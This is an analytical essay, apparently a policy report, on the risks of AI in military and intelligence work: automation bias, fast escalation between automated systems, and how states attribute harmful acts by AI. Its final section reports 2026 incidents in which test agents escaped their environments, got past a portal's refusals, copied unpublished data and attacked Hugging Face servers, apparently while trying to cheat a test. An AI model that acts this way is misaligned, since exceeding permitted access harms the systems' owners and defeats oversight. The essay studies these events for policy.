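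How the chatbot went wrong is not public, but such errors are easy to make when interpreting cargo manifests. Many goods with nuclear uses, such as vacuum pumps and high-strength steel, also have ordinary industrial uses, and a manifest may not show which use is intended. A language model produces fluent text even when the evidence is weak, so its guesses can read like findings.

The way people question a chatbot can make them more likely to miss its errors. A Princeton paper from February, described in Defense One (2026), found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence and keeps them within their existing biases. An analyst who already suspects a ship and asks whether its cargo could serve a weapons programme may get agreement that feels like confirmation.

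### What experiments show about automation bias

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied this problem in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by having 80 students carry out a simulated flight task. Some had only their instruments, which were always correct. Others also had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention and what to do. The aid was usually right, but the researchers had built in some failures.

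They measured two kinds of error:

- An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. When the aid stayed silent about an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time. Students without an aid managed 97 per cent.
- An error of commission is following a machine's wrong advice. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it in roughly two-thirds of cases.

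The omission result is more worrying for intelligence work. The students with the aid had all the information the others had, but did worse because they had stopped looking at it. The comparison covers only moments when the aid failed, so it does not show that people do worse with an aid overall. An aid that is right often enough could still prevent more errors than it causes.

Professionals can miss a machine's errors too, not just laboratory students with little at stake. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, 25 airline pilots flew a simulator that at one point gave a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine indicators were normal. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they said afterwards that a warning message alone would not be enough to justify it. About two-thirds remembered seeing at least one further sign of fire that had not been there.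 The sample is small, but these false memories suggest that asking an analyst afterwards whether other evidence supported the machine is a weak check.

A second person may not help much either. In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that crews of two were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the aid did not report and to follow its bad advice. Both crew members were looking at the same screen, and each may also have relied on the other to check it.

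### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The same pattern has led to deaths in war. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the jet's identification signal was probably not working.

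On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. The system was in automatic mode, so readying them allowed it to fire.

A review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot operators had learned to trust the system's software. The panel thought this trust suited a heavy missile attack, where hesitation would be fatal. But in 2003 the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so few threats among so many friendly flights, even a rare misclassification could easily lead operators to fire on a friendly aircraft.

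The Tornado's crew died partly because of the one-minute deadline. The officials dealing with the Chinese ship seem to have had more time. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so unless it is about to reach port, taking a few hours to check will usually do little harm. Some of the haste in intelligence work therefore comes from organisations rather than events. According to Ynetnews, veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence quickly.

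### Who trusts the machine too much?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested trust in AI in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults, in representative samples from nine countries, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. After giving a first answer, some participants received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser appeared to be.

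People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. How often people switched their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how the adviser was described.

The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their choices, so the study does not show how often a trained analyst would defer. Its pattern is still relevant to armed forces that are giving chatbots to millions of people at once, because this moves many users from no experience to a little, the level at which Horowitz and Kahn found the most misplaced trust. People can be familiar with a chatbot without knowing how it fails, and intelligence veterans told CNN that younger analysts who are used to the tools may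 be more inclined to trust them without enough scrutiny.

Newer research also suggests that people overtrust chatbots. In January 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, a habit they call "cognitive surrender". According to Defense One, users relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. If that holds for analysts, telling them that a chatbot can make mistakes will not be enough to prevent overtrust.

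### Rejecting sound advice

People can also trust algorithms too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to choose between forecasts by a person and by an algorithm. Participants who had watched the algorithm make errors were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion".

In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members, under stress and expecting an attack, reported that it was descending towards them. Better use of the system's data might have saved the airliner. By contrast, Stanislav Petrov was right to distrust the Soviet warning system in 1983.

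A general instruction to trust AI less would therefore replace some errors with others. An intelligence service that ignores a correct warning can also start a crisis, or lose the time it needed to prevent one. People need to match their trust in each answer to the evidence for it, which is difficult when, as in the ship case, they do not know that AI produced the answer.

### Marking AI-assisted reports

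The simplest remedy is to label AI-generated findings in reports. If the report on the ship had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo, an official could have asked for the manifest on the first day. According to Schuler, military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. The Pentagon has a rule that AI-written code counts as unverified until someone reviews it, and a similar rule would be easy to write for intelligence.

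However, a bare "AI-assisted" label would give readers almost no information once most reports involve AI at some stage. Recording what the AI did would be more useful, because correcting grammar is very different from identifying a cargo. The report should also point to the original records, so that readers can check the conclusion without going back through the chatbot. American intelligence agencies' analytic standards already require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty, and these standards could cover AI without much change.

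### Independent evidence

A label prompts someone to check, but the check needs evidence that does not share the original error. One alarm is rarely enough evidence on its own, because false alarms can far outnumber real cases. Suppose that a chatbot recognises 90 per cent of the ships that carry nuclear components and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the ships that do not. These figures are invented, and probably generous. Among a million ships, of which 100 carry such components, it would flag 90 of those 100 and 9,999 of the others, so fewer than one flagged ship in 100 would be a real case.

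An analyst usually has some reason to look at a particular ship, so the starting odds may be better than that. The table shows the chance that a flagged ship really carries components, given two different starting odds. The second alarm comes from a source that is as accurate as the chatbot and whose errors are independent of the chatbot's.

| Share of ships examined that carry components | After one alarm | After a second, independent alarm |
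|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 99% |

If the second source merely repeats the first, the chance is the same as it was after one alarm. Asking the same chatbot again adds little, and so does a second report that draws on the first. Once an AI-assisted report has circulated, other analysts may cite it, and a commander may then mistake their reports for independent sources. For the ship, independent evidence could have come from a nuclear specialist reading the original manifest, the port where the cargo was loaded, or the shipping company.

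Even a 48 per cent chance of nuclear components would justify some action. Launching aircraft while others check the evidence can be sensible, because the aircraft can turn back. Boarding is much harder to undo, so a reasonable rule would let preparations begin on weak evidence but require independent confirmation before boarding. Officials did something like this in the spring, but there is no sign that a rule required it, and they might not do it next time.

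### Training and the order of work

The evidence that training helps is mixed. In the study of two-person crews, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following bad advice) but not errors of omission (missing what the machine had left out). Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introductory course could also make people confident without teaching them enough to be careful. Practice on cases where the chatbot is wrong would probably help more than a lecture on how it works.

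Accountability seems to help too. In a separate experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The Pentagon's funding rules instead reward usage.

Reviewers could also form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI recommendation, for example by asking for their own decision first. These interfaces reduced overreliance more than adding explanations to the AI's advice did. Users liked them less, so a department that measures success by usage may be reluctant to adopt them. In the ship case, the analyst could have written down what the manifest showed before asking the chatbot, then compared its answer with those notes.

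### Where to spend reviewers' time

People stop checking partly because checking so rarely finds anything. Suppose one AI-assisted report in 200 contains a serious error, and a proper review takes half an hour. A reviewer would spend 100 hours, on average, to find each error. An analyst who handles ten reports a week would go about 20 weeks between errors, all the while under pressure to work faster. As the software improves, the wait gets longer and attention becomes harder to sustain.

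The level of review should depend on the consequences of acting on the AI's output. A summary of shipping news needs little attention, while a report that could send troops onto a foreign ship needs a full review before anyone moves to board. Analysts may not know how others will use a report, so whoever proposes to act on it should check it again.

Verification requires people who can do it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he also described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes a source familiar with military policy who told CNN that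 there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

The ship case does not show how often such errors occur. One source told CNN that it was not the only AI hallucination, meaning a false but credible output, to reach the intelligence community. Nobody has published a count of these errors or a comparison with those that analysts make without AI. The final check did work in the ship case, but very late, and the public learned of the error only because people leaked the story.

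Better American checks would also cover only American reports. According to Schuler, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had stopped an Iran-linked actor from using Claude to track US naval forces and build targeting material. An error in that work could have led to an attack on the wrong ship, and the United States could not have reviewed the work first.

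## What happens when rival AI systems react faster than people can step in?

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to reread the intelligence, but people have no such time when two automated systems respond to each other within seconds. Suppose State A's software detects an intruder on a military network, blocks the traffic and scans the computer it came from. State B's software classifies the scan as the start of an attack and disables the machine doing the scanning. State A's software classifies that as an attack and responds again. Each system follows its own rules, and neither side's designers planned the exchange. By the time an officer understands the first alert, the systems may have exchanged many more responses.

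One step of an exchange between automated systems occurred between two American ships on 25 February 1991. The battleship *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips, to decoy an incoming Iraqi missile. The frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx gun, which was in automatic mode, locked onto the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, but nobody was hurt. The exchange ended there because nothing on the *Missouri* fired back, though something might have if the ships had been hostile.

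### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented runaway exchange between automated systems took place on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. Prices were already falling on worries about Greek debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

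The fund manager's program was set to sell at a target of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 900, and if volume rose to 50,000, the target rose to 4,500. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers hold contracts only briefly, bought some of these contracts and soon began reselling them. Their trading raised the volume, which raised the program's sales target.

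Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-Mini lost about 3 per cent. Then, in 14 seconds, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings because they were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. The S&P 500 was down 4.35 per cent on the day at 2:40 and 8.58 per cent a few minutes later, according to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010). About $1 trillion in market value disappeared, though only temporarily (Rickli and Knappe, 2026, *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*).

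At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange would not carry them out. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The halt worked because it gave other traders a moment to change what they were doing.

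Even after the five-second pause, some shares of well-known companies sold for a penny, because many firms had switched off their trading systems and few buyers were left. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. Regulators then introduced a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes (CNNMoney, 2010). Under later versions of that rule, exchanges imposed 1,278 halts on 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015, and traders struggled to price funds whose component shares had stopped trading. Pausing one part of a connected system can therefore make the rest harder to understand.

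Researchers still disagree about how much the algorithms were to blame. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used transaction records to show that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. A 2014 version of the paper concluded that these traders contributed to the crash without causing it. So trading that was harmless on a calm day became harmful when one very large seller arrived in a nervous market, without any program having to malfunction or become more aggressive.

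### Where the comparison with war fails

The exchange in Chicago could stop everyone who traded there at once because it had authority over them all, but no one has that authority over the armed forces of China and the United States. Military losses are also harder to undo. After the crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. The regulators still needed almost five months to explain the crash, even with records of every order. Two hostile governments would each have only their own records and would have reasons to distrust any that the other shared.

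When prices fall in a market, they also eventually attract buyers who expect to profit, and their buying stops the fall. A state that has just lost a ship has no comparable incentive to de-escalate, although fear of a larger war may restrain it.

Other differences suggest that war is less likely than a market to escalate out of control. Trading programs have standing permission to trade thousands of times a minute, while most weapons need a person's order to fire. Trading programs also all respond to the same few prices, whereas military systems monitor different things in different places, so one system's action will often trigger no automatic reaction.

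### A simple feedback model

Suppose each side responds to the other's last act with one *r* times as large. If the first act has size 1, the *n*th response has size *r*ⁿ.

| Rounds | Each answer is 1.2 times the last act | Each answer is 0.9 times the last act |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 38 | 0.12 |

A fairly small difference in how strongly each side reacts therefore determines whether the twentieth response is 38 times the size of the first act or about an eighth of it. Even an exchange that fades does harm, because the first act and the 20 responses add up to almost nine times the first act.

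Whether an exchange grows or dies out depends on the product of the two sides' reaction factors. If A answers at 1.5 times and B at 0.6 times, each full cycle multiplies the exchange by 0.9, and it dies out. One restrained side can therefore stop an exchange with an aggressive one, but only if it is restrained enough to bring the product below 1. The biologist Michael Eisen described a case where the restraint was too weak in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). One bookseller's software set its price at 0.998 times a rival's, while the rival's software set its own at 1.27 times the first seller's, so each cycle multiplied the prices by just under 1.27. In April 2011 the price of a textbook on fly genetics rose from under $2 million to about $23.7 million in ten days. The prices changed only about once a day, so someone at either company could have stepped in, but apparently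 nobody was looking.

People can produce the same growth without meaning to. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues had pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers and told them to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by more than a third with each turn, because people underestimate the force they apply themselves. In this model, escalation happens with or without automation, but automation changes how many rounds fit into the time people need to notice it. At one answer a day, 20 rounds take almost three weeks. At one a second, they take 20 seconds, and another 280 rounds will have passed before an officer who needs five minutes to understand the situation can step in. In practice, the systems would by then have done everything they had the means and permission to do. Such exchanges therefore depend on limits that designers set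 beforehand.

A forced pause helps only if something changes during it. Suppose both systems must stop after five rounds, when responses have reached 2.5 times the size of the first act. If people then take over and answer each act with one 0.9 times as large, 15 more rounds bring the responses down to about half the size of the first act. If they switch the systems back on unchanged, the twentieth response still reaches 38 times the size of the first act, but later. People might also return from the pause angry and escalate by a larger factor than the software did.

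Unlike delaying deployment, a pause does not need the rival's agreement. If B's systems stop responding, A's systems have nothing new to respond to. One objection is that B may be under real attack, and that an enemy who knows about the pause will strike during it. The Chicago halt suggests a partial solution, since traders could still prepare orders but the exchange would not execute them. Military software could similarly keep detecting intrusions and protecting its own networks during a pause, while any action against the other side waited for a person to approve it.

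The model leaves out a good deal. Hostile acts cannot all be measured on a single scale, and a state may ignore ten small intrusions but react violently to an eleventh that crosses a threshold.

### Cyber defence

In the near future, a fast exchange between rival AI systems is most plausible on computer networks, where software already acts without waiting for approval and needs no fuel or travel time. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of an electricity grid. A defence system may have to cut off a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent a cascade of failures, but human approval takes minutes or longer, so requiring it would defeat the purpose of the cut-off.

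An escalating exchange is much more likely when a state's cyber defence reaches into someone else's network than when it only disconnects the state's own substation, which threatens no one, though it may black out a neighbour that shares the grid. In an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva (2025) describe how AI agents might learn to reach into other networks. One state's offensive agent learns that more aggressive attacks get through defences sooner, while the other state's defensive agent learns that "active defence", which can include striking back at the attacker's machines, protects its network better than blocking alone. Without human oversight and rules for managing escalation, the two could enter a "conflict spiral" with consequences outside the networks.

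What happens depends on what the agents are rewarded for. A defensive agent scored only on how well it protects its network can raise its score by disabling an attacker's server, even one that is in a hospital or belongs to a third country. Its designers could subtract points for any action outside the network, but they would have to decide how heavily to penalise a diplomatic crisis relative to a stolen file. The scenario also assumes that the agents keep learning from each other's moves. If states fix their systems' behaviour before use, the exchange can still escalate out of control, but the agents will not become more aggressive until someone retrains or reconfigures them.

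Most systems now in use follow preset rules, according to Yazdinejad and colleagues, and fully agentic defence remains "largely conceptual or early stage". Under current practice, the software in their grid scenario would need a person's authorisation to alter safety-critical equipment. Rickli and Knappe cite a study of more than 200 uses which found that 80 per cent of projects with several cooperating agents fail because of complexity and coordination problems. These are reasons to expect slow adoption, but both papers predate METR's August report on the OpenAI agents that attacked another company. Agents can evidently sustain a large cyber operation that nobody ordered. It is unknown whether two states' agents would respond to each other in the same way.

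Developers already use what the SIPRI essay calls circuit breakers, which stop an agent and call in a person when the agent's behaviour crosses a threshold. Most were designed for one company's agents. The essay proposes neutral test sites where agents from different developers could interact before release. That seems workable for commercial products but less so for military cyber agents, because a state that lent one to a rival for testing would reveal how to defeat it.

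### Intrusions into nuclear command networks

A cyber exchange would be most dangerous if it reached the networks that carry nuclear warnings and orders. A September 2026 Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describes two papers by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published together as Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson considers an autonomous system that malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or comes under someone else's control, and then interferes with a nuclear command network. Jiang considers a defensive system that responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other side mistakes the response for an attack and answers it before learning what happened. The experts warn that such an event could leave a government with minutes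 to decide whether its rival had attacked.

An AI agent could enter a nuclear command network by accident. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and a very large number of other networks and sensors connect to them. An agent sent to study fuel deliveries might follow a connection into a system that also carries nuclear messages. The defender's software might then isolate that system, and officers elsewhere would see a nuclear communications link go dead. They would have to work out whether the enemy or their own software had cut it.

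The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) finds that replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems makes American nuclear command faster and more resilient but also exposes it to new cyber vulnerabilities. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* in June 2026, say the Pentagon is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of these networks, but that nuclear uses are not currently a priority.

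The weakest part of the scenario is the assumption that leaders would have only minutes to decide. A broken link would put a government under that pressure mainly if it also feared that missiles were on their way or that it was about to lose the ability to retaliate. Engineers would probably have hours to find the fault in a calm period, but leaders might not believe they had that long during a war over Taiwan.

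### Drones and ships at close quarters

Ships and aircraft have physical limits that software lacks, but they can still meet too quickly for a person to supervise. Two warships heading straight for each other, each at 20 knots, close a one-kilometre gap in about 49 seconds. Two drones, each flying at 100 metres a second, close it in five. A remote operator who needs ten seconds to see and understand the situation cannot supervise the drones' encounter, no matter how much authority the rules give them.

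Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* argues that every AI-enabled platform a military adds creates more chances for an encounter to start a crisis. Crewed forces already have frequent close encounters. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea. Both crews knew that it was probably a show of resolve. Software trained to recognise an attack partly by speed and distance might not reliably distinguish a show of resolve from an attack. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar settings among the main risks of AI-powered weapons. A rival's newest drone is likely to be unfamiliar because militaries keep their tactics secret.

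Jamming can make this worse. A ship's crew that feels threatened by drones will often try to jam their radio links, which is well short of shooting. But jamming also cuts off the people supervising the drones, which then follow their preset instructions for a lost connection. The encounter ends if those instructions are to return home, but if they are to continue the mission or defend the group, nobody is left who can call the drones off. These instructions deserve as much attention from governments as the rules for opening fire.

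Rickli and Knappe point out that machines have already fought each other, in the Battle of Avdiivka in Ukraine. That was two years into a full-scale war, so it provides little evidence about whether a clash between machines could start one.

### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics have good reasons to think that few such exchanges would become wars. Fleets need days to move and armies need weeks, so a 20-second exchange can involve only weapons already in range and authorised to fire. The two sides might lose a few drones or a ship, and then people would decide what to do next.

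Leaders can choose not to respond to an incident with force. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died and China held the American crew of 24 for 11 days, but the two governments settled the matter by negotiation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved strikes and then cancelled them. He said killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Rickli and Knappe warn that machines may lower the threshold for using force because fewer soldiers are at risk. The Iranian case suggests the opposite effect, since the loss of a machine is easier to forgive. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the exchange kills anyone.

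The history of cyber conflict also supports the sceptics. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a self-spreading program aimed at Ukraine that caused roughly $10 billion of damage around the world. The American and British governments did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018, and the United States then imposed sanctions. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, found that cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to escalation. In nearly all those cases, however, people chose the response. The record shows that leaders tend to respond less severely than the act they are answering, but it is little evidence of how software would respond in their place.

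Faster machines can also give people more time. If software detects an intrusion in its first minute and contains it, leaders face a small incident instead of a national blackout and have less reason to retaliate. AI could also either increase or decrease nuclear risk, according to CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study for the State Department. A sensible rule would let software act automatically inside a state's own networks, which gives its leaders more time, but require a person's approval for action against another state's networks, which leaves leaders on both sides less time. The hard cases would be defences that unavoidably affect other states.

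The evidence for the danger itself is indirect, consisting of the flash crash, smaller accidents such as the *Jarrett*'s, and arguments about how agents would behave. The SIPRI essay and the papers by Yazdinejad and colleagues and by Rickli and Knappe present a spiral between states as a possibility, and there is no well-known case in which two states' automated systems drove each other into a conflict. This is fairly good evidence that it hasn't happened with ships or aircraft, because a government would struggle to hide a battle, but a short cyber exchange between two secret systems could end without the public in either country hearing of it.

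## How would a state read a harmful act by another country's AI?

A single act by an AI system can start a crisis if the injured state believes a foreign government ordered it. In the summer of 2026, governments had their first real practice at judging such acts, when commercial AI agents entered or probed systems they had no permission to use. OpenAI, an American company, ran most of the agents involved, and the first foreign government known to be affected was that of Australia, an American ally.

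### The Medicare portal

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a question about public spending on medicines in Australia. The agent tried a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got in anyway on 18 June, American time (early on 19 June in Canberra). It copied unpublished health statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The statistics were totals, and the government believes the agent did not access anyone's personal records.

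Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing what its models had done in training and testing, but did not tell the Australians until 10 September, when it emailed an address for public reports of security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI later said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts".

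Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to trace how OpenAI's email was handled. Staff opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived, began testing its claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusion on 24 September, Australian time. He described it as "obviously unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

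In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says they include mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI incidents and a possible criminal offence of "failure to prevent" harm by a model. The government has not published the review's findings. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

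OpenAI has since become faster at reporting improper access by its models. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to report another case, involving a New South Wales database, within 48 hours.

### Hugging Face and the American sites

During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal messaging. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped them, and on 16 July the company announced that an AI agent had broken in.

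OpenAI's own security alarm went off only on 19 July. Its staff made the connection to Hugging Face a day later, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they found out when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team had seen agents going online without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. At Minab, too, someone in the organisation had noticed the problem, but the people who needed to know had not heard about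 it.

The agents' activity on American government sites came to light in late September, partly through outsiders. Transluce, an AI research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. According to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also collected public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, using login details they had found online to get the Census Bureau data. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) also reports failed attempts on Canadian sites.

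The agencies reacted calmly. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that the SEC knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information and that the Education Department found no effect on its site. OpenAI said none of these events was a breach. Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, called the events "another example of a loss of human control".

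A common scale would help governments tell each other how serious they think an incident is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. Their lowest grade, "deviation", covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, and probably includes all the intrusions of 2026. But the scale does not cover intent, which a rival state would want to know first.

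### What would a rival have concluded?

OpenAI took 53 days to recognise its own agent's work in the Medicare case and nine in the Hugging Face case. Suppose a Chinese company's agent had entered an American health portal and American staff had noticed the next morning. Washington would have demanded an explanation from Beijing, which would have known less than Washington did. If Beijing had honestly answered that it didn't know, many American officials would have taken this for evasion. If it had denied everything, and the company had taken as long as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, the denial would have turned out to be false seven or eight weeks later, and Washington would have had little reason to believe the next one.

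Behaviour is a poor guide to intent in such cases. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report on the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do. A foreign spy preparing a later attack would do much the same. The best evidence that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test was their written reasoning, which OpenAI held. A rival government would have had to ask for those records and then decide whether to believe they were complete and genuine.

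Even outside experts who had no dispute with OpenAI could not always tell whose agents they were seeing. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that Transluce found activity aimed at other agencies, including the Justice Department, "some of which is not clearly attributable to OpenAI". Anthropic, Meta and Google have also reported misbehaving agents, so an unidentified agent could belong to any of several companies.

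A case between rival states followed within months. On 4 December The New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called ARTEX to enter systems at several agencies, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* includes Beijing's denial. ARTEX is open-source, so finding it in a network is weak evidence of who used it. The FBI had published a warning about the tool in November but didn't link it to these breaches or to China, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. When the breach of a CIA system first became public that month, nobody had named the attackers, according to Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*.

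President Trump played down the suspected intrusion, telling Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us." He responded more mildly to a suspected deliberate intrusion by a rival than Albanese did to an ally's runaway test. Governments expect to be spied on, and one that mistook an accident for espionage would usually do no more than protest. The mistake is more dangerous in systems such as power grids and nuclear command networks, where the same intrusion could be spying or preparation for an attack.

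It is also more dangerous when the defender has weapons ready and little time to decide. On 1 September 1983, a Korean airliner strayed far into Soviet airspace. Investigators for the UN's civil aviation agency concluded a decade later that the crew had not noticed the autopilot was holding a fixed compass heading. Soviet officers, who had seen many American spy planes, took the airliner for another one, and a fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments habitually see one another's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. That habit would be hard to keep in check when the act comes from an AI agent, which does have a goal and the skill to pursue it.

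### How accidents change what an incident means

How much a government should suspect a rival after an unexplained incident depends on how common accidents are. Suppose that hostile acts of a certain kind by the rival's AI happen once every 50 years on average, and that accidents that look the same happen equally often. An unexplained incident of that kind then has a 50 per cent chance of being hostile.

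Suppose the rival deploys many more agents, and accidents rise to 0.18 a year while hostile acts stay at 0.02. The probability that an incident is hostile falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.18), or 10 per cent. Incidents happen once every five years instead of once every 25, and each one is weaker evidence of hostility. These rates are invented, and they suit rare and serious acts, such as disabling a warning radar, better than ordinary spying, which is constant.

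Whether the second world is more dangerous depends on how often leaders respond to incidents. If one incident in ten led to a military response before, that made 0.004 responses a year. With five times as many incidents, the rate stays the same only if leaders now respond to one in 50. They might well do so if they believed that only 10 per cent of incidents were deliberate, but they would first have to know how common accidents had become, and companies are reluctant to disclose accidents. Leaders who still thought half of incidents were deliberate would go on responding to one in ten. That would make 0.02 responses a year, nine out of ten of them to accidents. This is a good argument for publishing incidents, even embarrassing ones that did no harm.

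The target of an intrusion is also evidence of whether it was hostile or accidental. Suppose 60 per cent of hostile acts and 5 per cent of accidents hit a military network, while 5 per cent of hostile acts and 50 per cent of accidents hit a public statistics site. A hostile act is then 12 times as likely as an accident to hit a military network, but only a tenth as likely to hit a statistics site.

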